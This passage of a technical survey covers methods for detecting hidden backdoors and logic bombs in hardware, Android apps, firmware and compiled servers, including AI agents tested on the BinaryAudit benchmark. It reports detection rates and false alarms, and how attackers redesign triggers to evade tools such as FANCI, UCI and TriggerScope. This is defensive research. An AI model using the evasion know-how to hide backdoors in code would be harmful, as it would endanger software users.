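| a = 0, b = 0 | normal | normal | normal | hidden–x, hidden–y, hidden–out |
| a = 0, b = 1 | normal | hidden | normal | normal–y, y–out |
| a = 1, b = 0 | hidden | normal | normal | normal–x, x–out |

Only the pair normal–out is left. The design would still have passed every test with a plain wire between these two signals, so UCI flags the logic between them.

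Hicks and colleagues tried this on three versions of Leon3, an open-source processor, each containing a different backdoor. They counted the flagged pairs as they added tests.

| Tests run so far | Legitimate pairs flagged, per version | Backdoor pairs flagged in the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 3,044 | 2, 54 and 8 |
| Suite supplied with the processor | 102 | 1, 8 and 1 |
| Also the official tests for its instruction set | 86 | 1, 8 and 1 |
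| Also five tests by the researchers | 38 | 1, 8 and 1 |

UCI caught all three backdoors, but most of the pairs it still flagged after all the tests were harmless, so deleting the flagged logic could have broken the processor. The researchers' larger system, BlueChip, instead replaces the logic with a wire and adds a check that raises an alarm whenever the original logic would have given a different result. Software then carries out the current instruction in another way, following the processor's published specification.

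This blocked all three backdoors, although in one version the processor then got stuck. Ordinary programs ran correctly and were less than 2% slower on average. Some of them set off the alarm because they needed logic that the tests had left unused. A job that compiled software set it off most often. That job switched frequently between user programs and the operating system, and the tests had apparently covered this switching poorly.

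*Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) showed that malicious circuits can evade UCI, and argued that any similar method based only on tests will run into difficulty.

### Measuring influence without tests

FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification), a tool from 2013, needs no tests. It measures how often one wire in a circuit can influence another by computing a *control value*, the share of all possible input settings in which flipping the first wire changes the second.

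If a gate is on only when both of its inputs are on, each input has a control value of 1/2. A circuit version of the guard in the postage function would receive the weight on 16 wires and switch on its output only for 48,611 grams. Flipping one wire would change the output only if the other 15 already matched, so each wire's control value would be 1/2^15, or about 0.00003.

Checking every setting would take too long for a large circuit, so FANCI tries a fixed number of random ones, such as 10,000. For the postage guard, it would usually find no setting in which the flip changes the output, so it would estimate the control value as zero. It then combines the values for each output, for example by averaging them, and flags outputs with unusually low results. FANCI treats all settings as equally likely, so a legitimate check for one rare code gets the same low value as a secret trigger of the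 same length.

On 18 designs from TrustHub, a public collection of hardware backdoors, FANCI flagged at least one wire of every backdoor. It wrongly flagged about 8% of the smallest design and less than 1% of the others. However, Zhang, Yuan and Xu note in *DeTrust* that flagging the parts that tests did not cover also catches many of the TrustHub backdoors, so the benchmark isn't very demanding. They also point out that the results depend on the cut-off, because a high one flags many harmless wires and a low one may miss a backdoor.

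A 2013 contest was a harder test, because research teams designed backdoors specifically to get past FANCI. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, describe how FANCI's developers ran the tool and then spent about an hour per design examining what it flagged. They found all the rarely active backdoors but only a few of the frequently active ones. FANCI isn't meant to find frequently active backdoors, which ordinary testing is more likely to expose, so the developers recommend using both. The following year, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could redesign a backdoor's trigger so that neither FANCI nor UCI would flag it.

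### Deleting what a workload does not need

In software, the closest equivalent is *debloating*, which removes code that a particular user doesn't need, such as support for an obsolete image format. The user usually supplies a workload, a set of test runs that represents what the program must still do. Debloating aims to leave attackers less code to exploit, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor.

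CHISEL (2018) deletes a piece of a program's source code, compiles the rest and runs the tests. If they still pass, the piece stays out and CHISEL tries another. RAZOR (2019) records the machine code instructions that run during the tests and builds a new version of the program from them. If a later run reaches code that RAZOR left out, the program stops.

Suppose the workload for the postage function is the two parcels, of 500 and 2,000 grams, and the tests check only the price. Both tools could remove the hidden message even if no one knew it was there. CHISEL could also delete the labels "heavy" and "light", since no test checks them, while RAZOR would keep them because they ran. If the workload contained only the light parcel, CHISEL could reduce the function to a fixed price of 4, which would charge too little for heavy parcels.

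Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) tested ten debloating tools on 20 programs in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*. CHISEL reduced simple programs to 32% of their original size on average, but reduced programs of medium complexity only to 98%. RAZOR's versions of the simple programs were 17% larger than the originals, because RAZOR keeps the old code in the file and blocks it from running.

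Many of the reduced programs did not work. On the medium and complex programs, only 22% of attempts across all tools produced a version that could complete a performance test. The researchers then compared those versions with the originals on a wide range of inputs. Only 13% of all attempts also passed this check, with one of the passing programs coming from CHISEL and none from RAZOR. The others crashed, gave wrong results or still contained features that the tool should have removed.

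*Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much necessary code the tools delete. The researchers chose one feature to keep in each of 11 programs, such as compressing files. Two people independently cut each program down by hand to the code for that feature and its error handling. They agreed closely on which lines to keep, and the researchers used the results to judge the tools.

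| Tool | Basis for deleting code | Necessary code deleted | Unnecessary code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHISEL | Tests pass without it | 73% | 10% |
| BLADE | Tests pass without it | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | Tests did not run it | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | As Cov, but static analysis rescues related code | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% | 85% |
| TRIMMER | Static analysis | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% | 80% |

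These are averages over the programs each tool could process. The researchers counted lines for the first four tools and whole functions for the other three, so the two groups are only roughly comparable. They could not measure RAZOR this way because its output is machine code.

CHISEL's error rates mean that it removed nearly four-fifths of the directory-creation program `mkdir`, including two-thirds of the necessary lines. BLADE altered `rm`, which deletes files, by removing a check that stops the program from following a directory's links to itself and to its parent. When BLADE tested whether the altered `rm` still worked, the program deleted a system directory and crashed the test environment.

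Much like UCI, CHISEL and BLADE target code that doesn't affect the test results, even if it ran. In software, this criterion targeted more necessary code than looking only at what ran. For example, BLADE removed the locks that stop parallel parts of a sorting program from changing the same data at once. The tests still passed because the resulting errors appear only with unlucky timing or under heavy load.

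Neither evaluation included planted backdoors, so neither measured how many debloating would remove. Debloating should remove a payload if the workload never triggers it. But the loader in the npm package indexed-btree ran whenever a program stored an item, so debloating with any realistic workload would have kept it.

### How much legitimate code goes untested

The main objection to treating unexecuted code as suspect is that there is so much of it. Cov deletes code that the tests did not run, so its results give a rough measure of how much. On the ten programs it could process, Cov deleted about 40,000 of the 72,000 lines that the human annotators considered necessary. The share ranged from 22% for the compression program bzip2 to 72% for `date`, which displays the time. A ten-line backdoor in one of these programs would have made up about one in 4,000 of the deleted lines across all ten,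 even without counting the unnecessary lines that Cov also deleted.

The figure is probably too high for a well-tested project, because the tests came from earlier debloating studies and covered only one function of each program. A developer's full suite would run more of the code. But a suite that just meets NIST's recommended minimum of 80% statement coverage may leave a fifth of the statements untested, or 20,000 in a program with 100,000.

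Much of this untested code handles errors. Bilal and colleagues distinguish errors that a user's input can cause from errors that depend on the machine. Naming too many files when running `uniq`, which removes repeated lines from text, is an error of the first kind. The program normally stops with a message, but after CHISEL and BLADE deleted the code that handles this error, it entered an endless loop.

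As an example of the machine kind, the researchers describe the code in `mkdir` that reports a failure to create a directory. To run it, a tester might have to fill up the file system or simulate a faulty disk. No existing debloating test suite attempts this, and the researchers conclude that writing more tests of the usual kind won't solve the problem. That is a fair criticism of suites that vary only the input, but a suite could also simulate failures.

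Error handling code rarely runs because errors are rare, but it is needed when they occur. Deleting it can, for example, cause data loss when a disk fills up. Reviewers expect such code to be untested, so a lack of tests is only weak evidence that a particular error handler contains a backdoor.

### Ranking code for review

Even if the signal doesn't justify deleting code, a reviewer can use it to decide what to read first. A mistake then wastes some reading time instead of breaking the program.

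The Leon3 results suggest how well this can work. In one of the three versions, UCI reduced 3,051 pairs to 39, one of which belonged to the backdoor. The five extra tests cleared 48 of the 86 legitimate pairs still under suspicion but none of the backdoor's. A tester who knows what a piece of legitimate code is for can usually write a test that runs it, but can't write one for a trigger nobody has told them about. Testers can therefore use the list of untested code to decide which tests to write, and each good test removes legitimate code from the list while the backdoor stays on it.

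Software projects can do the same with their coverage reports, although they start with a much longer list of unexecuted code. They can shorten the list by simulating failed disks and lost connections, and by checking only recent changes.

Some code will remain unexecuted despite efforts to run it. A project could leave this code in place and record the first time it runs in real use, much as BlueChip raises an alarm without stopping the processor. If the code is a backdoor, the record would come too late to prevent the first intrusion, but it could preserve the input that triggered the backdoor.

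## Static detection of suspicious conditions

The usefulness of a list of unexecuted code depends on the tests that produced it. Static analysis needs no tests and can examine a branch however rarely it runs, so rarity alone does not hide a backdoor from it. To evade static analysis, a backdoor needs a guard condition that looks legitimate, and according to the fourth premise, hidden branches have one.

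This fragment could come from the post office software:

```
 1  if now - last_backup > minutes(30):
 2      back_up()
 3  if now > date(2027, 1, 1):
 4      download_new_prices()
 5  if now > date(2027, 3, 1):
 6      print("You found the hidden branch.")
```

All three conditions depend on the clock, and the last two have the same form. Someone who knows that postal prices change on 1 January will accept line 3 and question line 5, but a tool that has only the code must distinguish them some other way. Much of the research on this problem deals with Android apps, which app stores must check in very large numbers, often without the source code.

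### How TriggerScope judges a guard

*TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi et al., 2016) proposed looking mainly at the guard and much less at the payload. Its example is a navigation app for soldiers that starts giving needlessly long routes after a fixed date. The app needs the phone's location and a network connection for its ordinary work, so only the date check is suspicious, and a tool that looks for unusual permissions or data flows would miss it.

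Their tool, TriggerScope, works on the compiled app in four steps.

1. It works out what each condition compares. In compiled code, line 5 shrinks to a test of whether some number is zero, and the date is no longer visible there. TriggerScope uses symbolic execution to follow values that come from the clock, the phone's location and incoming text messages. It can then restore the condition to "the current time is after 1 March 2027".
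2. It works out the path condition for each block of code by going backwards from the block to the start of the function. It joins the conditions along one route with "and", joins alternative routes with "or", and simplifies the result.
3. It classifies the conditions. A condition is suspicious if it compares the current time with a fixed date, tests whether the phone is inside a fixed area, or compares a text message or its sender with a fixed pattern.
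4. It checks whether a suspicious condition controls a sensitive operation, which means almost anything that requires an Android permission or uses the file system. If the guarded code only sets a variable that a later condition tests, the search continues behind that later condition.

The simplification in step 2 prevents a flood of false alarms. Let *p* be "the date is after 1 March 2027" and *q* be "the counter is open". Any code that follows line 6 runs whether or not the date has passed, so its path condition is

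(*p* and *q*) or (not *p* and *q*) = *q*.

Without this step, everything after a date check would appear to depend on the date.

In the post office fragment, TriggerScope should accept line 1, because it measures the time since the last backup and involves no fixed date. Lines 3 and 5 are both suspicious. The tool would report line 3, although it is legitimate, because downloading prices requires network access. It would ignore line 5, because printing a message is harmless. If the payload behind line 5 also used the network, the tool would report both lines, and a person would have to decide which was legitimate.

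### Thirty-five alarms

Fratantonio and colleagues selected 9,582 apps from Google's app store that used the clock, location or text messages, and assumed that all were benign. TriggerScope flagged 35. The published false-positive rate of 0.38% is 35 out of the 9,313 benign apps that the researchers counted as analysed, although the tool finished only 81% to 85% of the apps in each of the three categories within its one-hour limit. The false-positive rate was about 0.2% for conditions on time and on location, but 1.5% (17 of 1,138 apps) for conditions on text messages.

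The researchers examined all 35 apps by hand. Many of the conditions had an obvious purpose, such as ending a trial period, counting down to an event or greeting travellers who arrive at Yamagata station in Japan. But two apps contained something like a backdoor. One would send the phone's position to anybody who texted it two particular words. The other let owners lock and unlock their phones by texting a keyword of their own, but it also accepted a long string the developer wrote into the code. The researchers installed the app and unlocked a locked phone with that string.

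They still counted both apps as false positives, because they had in advance classed every app from the store as benign. Reclassifying the two would hardly change the rate, but it would mean that two of the 35 alarms were real, in apps nobody had suspected.

The tool also detected all the malicious apps, but there were only 14. A team working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, had written 11 to resemble state-sponsored malware, and the other three were real. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 81%. The set was also too easy to reveal much about the later steps. Flagging every app with any condition on time, location or messages would have caught all 14, along with 1,386 benign apps. The later steps removed 97% of those false alarms, but 14 apps are too few to estimate how many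 other logic bombs those steps would also have removed.

The researchers looked for missed cases by checking 82 apps that a final filter had removed, mostly because of harmless comparisons with 0 or −1, and a random 20 in which the tool had found nothing suspicious. They found no logic bombs, but they more or less concede that 20 apps, at about ten minutes each, is a small sample.

Examining guards still worked much better on these apps than the alternatives tested. Kirin, which classifies an app by the permissions it requests, missed eight of the 14 malicious apps. DroidAPIMiner, which compares the operations an app uses with those of known malware, missed 11. FlowDroid, which tracks sensitive data and was not designed to detect malware, flagged 69% of the benign apps.

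### A replication with half a million apps

TriggerScope was not publicly available, so Samhi and Bartel (2021) wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description for *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. They ran it on 508,122 apps chosen at random from a research collection. TSOpen finished analyzing 405,810 of them (79.9%) within an hour each and flagged 99,651 of these, almost a quarter. Time-related conditions made up 98% of the suspicious conditions it found.

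There were too many flagged apps to examine by hand, so Samhi and Bartel looked them up on VirusTotal, which runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners. No scanner detected malware in 69,822 of the flagged apps. Dividing this number by all 405,810 analysed apps gives the lowest false-positive rate they report, 17.2%. With stricter definitions of malware, the rate rises to 24.6%.

These figures are not directly comparable with TriggerScope's 0.38%. The denominator includes malicious apps, which can't produce false positives, so the rate among benign apps must be higher. If a quarter of the analysed apps were malicious, for example, 17.2% would become 23%. Scanner results also don't reliably show whether an individual condition is malicious. Samhi and Bartel found many known malware apps in which the flagged condition had nothing to do with the malicious code, and an app that no scanner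 recognises as malware may still contain an undiscovered logic bomb.

A second test came closer to the original. The original list of apps was lost, so Samhi and Bartel collected 11,338 apps from Google's store that VirusTotal classified as clean, matching the number in each category of TriggerScope's initial set. TSOpen flagged 3,099 of them, and the paper reports a false-positive rate of 27.3%. That rate is a share of all 11,338 apps, including those TSOpen failed to finish analyzing. TriggerScope's published rate excludes unfinished apps. Calculated the same way, TSOpen's rate is 42.5%.

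| Benign apps still flagged | TriggerScope (of 9,313) | TSOpen (of 7,297) |
|---|---|---|
| With a suspicious condition | 462 (5.0%) | 4,824 (66%) |
| With a sensitive operation behind it | 117 (1.3%) | 3,636 (50%) |
| After removing comparisons with 0 and the like | 35 (0.38%) | 3,099 (42%) |

The list of sensitive operations mattered a great deal, while the age of the apps and the time limit did not explain the difference. TSOpen's list had 12,755 entries, including the operation that puts text on the screen. In a later run that ignored common libraries, only 15 entries accounted for 81% of the alarms. Libraries had produced 43.5% of the original alarms. The TriggerScope paper mentions no filter for libraries, and Samhi and Bartel could not find out whether the tool had one.

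The table suggests another cause, because the two tools already differ by a factor of 13 before sensitive operations are considered. One of TSOpen's false alarms was a loop in a card-scanning library that keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit runs out. Like line 1 of the fragment, this loop measures elapsed time. TriggerScope numbers its clock readings to distinguish such checks from comparisons with fixed dates. If TSOpen distinguishes them less precisely, that could explain much of the gap, since nearly all its alarms concerned time.

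Samhi and Bartel did get the rate down to about 0.3% by deleting sensitive operations from the list at random, but they had to remove more than 11,500 of them, or 90%. On a separate set of malicious apps, TSOpen missed 45.7% with the full list and between 70% and 95% with the shortened one. Because these were malicious apps in general, many may have contained no logic bomb to find, so the increase is more informative than the miss rates themselves. Samhi and Bartel also reached 0.3% by examining only code in the app's own package, its main named group of files. In some apps this leaves out more than 93% of the code, and an attacker could evade the check just by renaming the package.

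The original researchers read the replication and found no significant problem with its approach or TSOpen's design. TSOpen found the known logic bombs in the three real malicious apps, plus one that the original paper hadn't reported. The method can therefore find logic bombs, but whether it can do so with few false alarms depends on details missing from the published description.

### How many alarms are real

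A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if bad apps are rare enough. Let *b* be the share of apps that are bad, *d* the share of bad apps that a tool detects, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose one app in 10,000 is bad and the tool detects 90% of bad apps. Among 10,000 apps, it will find 0.9 bad ones on average. With a false-positive rate of 0.3%, it will also flag about 30 good ones, so about 3% of its alarms are real. With a false-positive rate of 17%, it will flag about 1,700 good ones, and about one alarm in 1,900 is real.

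| Bad apps | Real alarms at 0.3% false positives | Real alarms at 17% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 0.05% |

The share of apps that contain backdoors is unknown. The TriggerScope study found two backdoors in a collection of 21,747 apps, or about one in 10,900. This is a minimum for the collection, because the tool examined fewer than half of the apps and looked for only three kinds of guard condition.

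It may also be impossible to have 90% detection and 0.3% false positives at once. If TSOpen's shortened list detects 5% to 30% of bad apps, only between one in 600 and one in 100 alarms are real.

A tool can be worth running even if 97% of its alarms are false. At ten minutes per alarm, checking 31 alarms for every 10,000 apps takes about five hours, which an app store could easily manage. With a 17% false positive rate, finding the same 0.9 bad apps would take 284 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work.

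Checking each alarm may take less time when an app is already under suspicion. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand and say that TSOpen's reports let them locate malicious code in less than two minutes on average. False alarms are a minor nuisance for an analyst who knows that an app is malicious and wants to find the malicious code.

### Comparing a guard with ordinary guards

TriggerScope's rules cover three kinds of input and are the same for every app, although a check on the user's location is more suspicious in a calculator than in a map app. *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Alecci, Samhi and colleagues) describes two tools that learn what ordinary guards look like and report unusual ones. Difuzer (2022) uses one standard of what is ordinary for all apps, while Difuzer++ (2024) uses a separate standard for each group of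 similar apps.

Both tools first find conditions that depend on the phone or its surroundings. The researchers listed 1,285 operations that supply such information, from the battery to the name of the mobile network. The tools track these values through the app with FlowDroid, which can only follow a value to a function call. Since a condition isn't a function call, the tools insert a dummy call before each condition and pass it the values being tested.

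They then describe each guard by nine numbers. Several count sensitive operations in the guarded code, or functions that the app uses nowhere else. Others record whether the guarded code starts background work or uses techniques that make it harder to analyse. One records whether the guarded code uses the value that the condition tested. A program has an obvious reason to check for a network connection if it then uses the connection, but the code for the hidden message in the postage function doesn't use the weight.

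The last number measures how different the two branches are. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sensitive operations in each branch, it is

1 − (operations in both *A* and *B*) / (operations in *A* or *B*).

Suppose one branch reads the location and sends a message, while the other only sends a message. They share one operation out of two, so the difference is 1/2. If the second branch did neither, the difference would be 1.

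A *one-class support vector machine* draws a boundary around most of the guards in a training set of clean apps and treats any guard outside it as abnormal. Training it requires no examples of logic bombs, which are scarce. In 10,000 malicious apps, the first step found an average of 14.6 guards per app in the developers' own code, of which an average of 0.24 fell outside the boundary.

Difuzer flagged 259 of these apps. The researchers checked 102 by hand and found that the flagged guard controlled a suspicious operation in all but one, which they report as a precision of 99%. However, only 30 of the 102 contained a confirmed logic bomb, and that is the number that matters to somebody looking for one. HSOMiner, an older tool, was also very precise at finding hidden sensitive operations, but it found them in 18.7% of more than 300,000 apps, and most such operations are legitimate.

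Difuzer++ sorts apps into 49 groups. Its best version does this by using a language model to compare their app store descriptions. The researchers compared several ways of grouping on 3,743 malicious apps that Difuzer had never analysed. One logic bomb Difuzer++ found was in a simple bubble-shooting game, which looked up the nearest mobile phone mast before doing anything malicious.

| How the tool groups apps | Apps flagged | Apps checked by hand | Logic bomb confirmed |
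|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Difuzer) | 132 | 46 | 6 (13%) |
| Category in Google's store | 383 | 58 | 20 (34%) |
| Similar words in the description (K-means) | 256 | 54 | 13 (24%) |
| Topics in the description (LDA) | 45 | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| Language model's reading of the description (G-CatA) | 189 | 51 | 30 (59%) |

The paper's main comparison, an increase from 29.7% to 58.8%, understates the gain because the first figure comes from the earlier set of apps. On the same apps, the increase was from 13% to 59%. If the samples are representative, the best version would have found logic bombs in about 110 apps and Difuzer in about 17. Grouping can also hide a logic bomb by making it look normal for its group. On 45 apps with known logic bombs, the best version missed nine, though the test favoured Difuzer because it had originally found all 45.

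All these percentages come from apps already known to be malicious, and Alecci and colleagues give no false-positive rate for clean apps. The closest substitute is a check on the training data, in which Difuzer rejected 0.09% of ordinary guards and Difuzer++ rejected 1.44%. If a clean app had 15 guards, each rejected independently at these rates, Difuzer would flag about 1% of clean apps and Difuzer++ about 20%. The 20% figure is surely too high, since the best version of Difuzer++ flagged only 5% of the malicious apps, but even a few per cent would produce far more false alarms than real ones in a store where one app in 10,000 is malicious.

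Alecci and colleagues also ran a reconstruction of TriggerScope on the first 10,000 malicious apps. They checked 102 of the apps it flagged, and 97 had no logic bomb where it had reported one. In the same 102 apps, Difuzer found seven logic bombs and TriggerScope found five, with only two in common. Samhi worked on both this comparison and the TSOpen replication, so the two poor results for TriggerScope aren't independent.

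Such comparisons are difficult because researchers rarely have apps in which they know the location of every logic bomb. In *TriggerZoo*, Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein (2022) tried to fill this gap with a set of Android apps into which a program had inserted logic bombs. Any such set is limited to the kinds of logic bomb that the program can insert.

### Secret inputs in servers and firmware

These methods are hard to carry over from phone apps to the servers and routers where most of the known backdoors were found. A program that handles FTP commands or web requests mostly compares incoming text with fixed patterns. TriggerScope's rule for text messages would therefore flag every legitimate command along with the secret one in ProFTPD. Phone apps already show signs of this problem, since several of the 17 alarms in apps that read text messages came from banking codes and simple message formats.

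According to Kokkonis and colleagues, an analyst using Firmalice, a 2015 firmware analysis tool, first marks an operation that only logged-in users should be able to reach. Firmalice discards the parts of the program that do not affect whether this operation runs, then uses symbolic execution on the rest to search for inputs that reach it. The tool therefore needs no test for whether a guard looks suspicious.

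Suppose a login accepts either the customer's own password, which is stored elsewhere, or the word "teapot", which is written in the code. A solver can't derive the customer's password from the program, but it can get "teapot" from the path condition. If a solver can produce a working password from the program alone, so can anyone else who has the program, however innocent the branch looks. This considerably weakens the fourth premise for backdoors that use a hard-coded password.

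Firmalice detects only ways to bypass a login, and the analyst has to study the machine code by hand to find which operation to mark. It would also fail on a guard like the one in XZ Utils, because the private key needed to pass it isn't in the program.

HumIDIFy, from 2017, infers what kind of service a program provides and checks whether the program does anything unusual for that service, such as a web server using the wrong network protocol. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that this check can't detect a hard-coded password, because using one looks like an ordinary login.

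Stringer, also from 2017, searches machine code for fixed pieces of text that are likely to be part of a trigger. It found four of the 17 backdoors in ROSARUM, those in PHP, ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile. It took six minutes for PHP and a few seconds for each of the others. It missed all four router backdoors, although it specialises in firmware, and the password in sudo, which is in the code as plain text.

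Kokkonis and colleagues say that Stringer produced 44 times as many false positives as ROSA. Reviewers had to inspect an average of 308 strings per program with Stringer and seven inputs with ROSA. All the programs contained a backdoor, so the ratio compares reviewers' workloads, not false-positive rates on clean software. It probably understates the difference in work, because an expert has to find where the program uses each string before judging it.

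Stringer's published examples show how difficult it is to judge whether suspicious code is a backdoor. One was a set of fixed login details in a TRENDnet device, which later researchers treated as a backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues investigated and concluded that the code only handled customers who had left their password empty.

Stringer is the only one of these three firmware tools that still works on modern systems, so the other two evaluations are hard to repeat. Kokkonis and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on Lily that tools for checking compiled programs for backdoors still require a lot of manual work, either to reconstruct the code or to dismiss false alarms.

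### Conditions that don't look like conditions

Before a tool can judge a branch, it has to recognise that there is one. Android lets an app hand a task to the operating system with instructions about when to run it, roughly like this:

```
schedule(print_message, only_if="charging")
```

The condition is a setting, not an `if` statement, and it is checked in Android's own code, which analysis tools usually leave out to save time. Nothing in the app calls `print_message` directly, so a tool that doesn't model this mechanism may never analyze the scheduled code.

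*Resolving Conditional Implicit Calls to Improve Static and Dynamic Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2026) identifies 21 Android classes (named groups of functions) that can schedule code to run when a condition is met. The conditions include a delay, the type of network, the battery level and whether the phone is idle. Legitimate apps use these mechanisms widely, so their presence alone is little evidence of a backdoor. The paper's tool, Archer, adds the missing links between the code that schedules a task and the code that runs later, so other tools can follow them.

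An attacker can also leave the guard visible and make it resemble the surrounding code. *Beyond Conventional Triggers*, presented in 2026, reports triggers that blend into an app's normal functions and evade current detectors.

The fourth premise therefore holds better for some guards than for others. A tool can infer very little from a date or a time limit, because ordinary programs are full of them. The long unlocking string in the phone-locking app was conspicuous once TriggerScope had isolated the condition. A secret command in a file server is in between, because it sits among dozens of real commands and only someone who knows the protocol will notice that it doesn't belong. A human reviewer or, increasingly, a language model still has to decide what a piece of code is for.

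When a tool reports the exact condition, however, a tester can create it and watch what happens. Fratantonio and colleagues confirmed the unlocking string this way, with a single text message. Archer also identifies the conditions the phone must meet, so that a tester can set them before running the app.

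## Machine-learning models that read code

TriggerScope can't distinguish a date check that applies new prices from one that triggers a hidden payload if both use the network. A language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, can also use general knowledge to connect 1 January with a price change, 1,000 grams with a weight limit, and most of a file server's commands with the published FTP standard. 1 March, 48,611 grams and one unfamiliar command would still need an explanation.

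A model that evaluates code by its meaning also relies on names and comments, which the person hiding a branch also writes. If that person wrote a comment in the postage function claiming that 48,611 grams was the weight of a standard crate, neither a model nor a human reviewer could disprove it from the code alone.

Language models now often do this work as *agents* that can use tools. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes how such an agent searches a project's files, follows data flows, and runs code and tests. The agent forms a hypothesis about a flaw, then checks and revises it. Older learned detectors only label a fixed piece of code. An agent can combine static and dynamic analysis by reading the code to find a guard and then trying out the trigger.

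### Backdoors in compiled servers

*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) presents BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find backdoors in machine code. The researchers added backdoors by hand to four open-source network programs: the web server lighttpd, the login server Dropbear, the load balancer Sozu, and dnsmasq, which gives devices their network addresses. They compiled the programs without *symbols*, the names of functions and variables.

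An analyst can use a decompiler to turn machine code back into something like source code, but the names don't come back. If the postage function were written in C, the hidden branch might look like this afterwards:

```
if (param_1 == 0xbde3) {
    FUN_00101a20("You found the hidden branch.");
}
```

The number 48,611 is still there in hexadecimal, but the words "postage" and "grams" are gone, and they provided most of the evidence about what the condition is for.

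The agents could use the free analysis tools Ghidra and Radare2. In most tasks they had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor, which they were unlikely to guess because the programs often had hundreds or thousands of functions. In a few tasks the agents received three programs and only had to pick out the ones with backdoors. These tasks were no easier, although the researchers had expected them to be.

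The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. Gemini 3 Pro found 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%. Taken together, all the models tested reported nonexistent problems in clean programs 28% of the time.

Opus 4.5 took less than five minutes to find a backdoor in lighttpd that ran commands hidden in a web request. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each library used and found one for running commands. It traced that call to the function containing it, decompiled the function, and checked that the main program called it, which ruled out dead code.

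This library still contained the function's name, which included the words "debug header". In its notes, the agent described a debug-header function that runs commands as a classic backdoor pattern. A careful attacker would have chosen a less revealing name.

The agent also worked backwards from the payload to the guard, whereas TriggerScope starts with the guard. The agent's approach works if the payload needs a conspicuous operation, such as running a command, but it would have no starting point for finding a hidden branch that set one customer's postage to zero.

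### A backdoor found and dismissed

The backdoor in dnsmasq was seven lines long and ran any command that arrived in an invented field of a network message. Opus 4.6 found the right function and the instruction that ran the command. But it misclassified the code as dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running a script when a device receives an address, and moved on to other functions.

This failure is close to what the fourth premise predicts, because the agent mistook the hidden branch for legitimate code that handles an occasional event. But it also skipped an obvious check, since, as Grabowski and colleagues point out, it never looked at where the command came from. The server's owner chooses a legitimate script, whereas this command could come from any device that sent a message. Tracing the data flow would have exposed the difference, and conventional static tools can often do that automatically.

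Some agents also wasted effort by decompiling functions at random or searching only for a few obvious keywords. Others used up their *context*, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, on harmless libraries. So a small, rarely executed branch is easy to miss in a large program, even though it is no harder to read than any other branch.

The false alarms could be quite specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would run as a command any text a user entered in its data-retention setting. In the source code, the server accepts only a number for that setting and never runs it.

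A tester could have disproved that report by starting the server with a harmless command in the setting. Testers can check most reported triggers this way, but not one that needs a secret key, like the trigger in XZ Utils. When a report says a program is clean, the tester has nothing to try. A missed backdoor is therefore harder to correct than a false alarm, as long as there are few enough alarms to check.

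### What the scores leave open

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, later listed 26 models and 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the best detection rate of 49% but flagged 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex detected 46% of backdoors and flagged no clean programs on its highest reasoning setting, but detected only 9% on its standard setting. GPT-5.4 similarly rose from 2% on the standard setting to 18% on the highest, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

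A small benchmark can show no false positives even when the true rate is above zero. Quesma's *claude-opus-4.5* records 99 runs of that model, three per task. If GPT-5.2 Codex also had 99 runs, all on clean programs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3% under the 3/*n* rule. Only some of the tasks used clean programs, so the actual limit is higher.

Grabowski and colleagues say that practical malware detection needs a false-positive rate below 0.001%. Confirming such a rate would take about 300,000 runs on clean code without a false alarm, which would cost over $600,000 at Opus 4.5's average of about $2 per run. Neither Lily's 0.2% on harmless commits nor TriggerScope's published 0.38% meets this standard. The standard makes sense for a scanner that checks millions of mostly harmless programs, but a company examining a dozen router models could accept a much higher rate.

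Running an agent several times might find more backdoors. If every run of Gemini 3.1 Pro had an independent 49% chance of finding a backdoor, three runs would find it 87% of the time. If each run also had an independent 17% chance of flagging a clean program, three runs would flag 43% of clean programs at least once. But if the model finds the same half of the backdoors on every run, repeating it would only add false alarms.

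Overall scores can also mix different skills. Quesma's page lists an overall pass rate of 58% for Opus 4.5 and a rate of 37% for finding backdoors. The overall rate is higher because it also includes clean programs and exercises in using a decompiler.

The benchmark's backdoors were fairly easy to find. The researchers did not disguise them much or put them in obscure parts of the code, and they think a skilled human analyst would spot them without much trouble. These models would probably have caught a more careful attacker less than half the time. But the newest models on the results page belong to the GPT-5.4 generation and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The 49% is therefore a poor estimate of what a current agent would find, and could be too high or too low.

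The tasks most relevant to rarely executed code involve time bombs, which are logic bombs set off by a date. Harbor's *binary-audit*, a list of 46 tasks in version 1.0 of the benchmark, includes time bombs in the web server Caddy. But Caddy is written in Go, and Grabowski and colleagues left Go programs out of their tests because the free decompilers couldn't handle them.

### Source code and small changes

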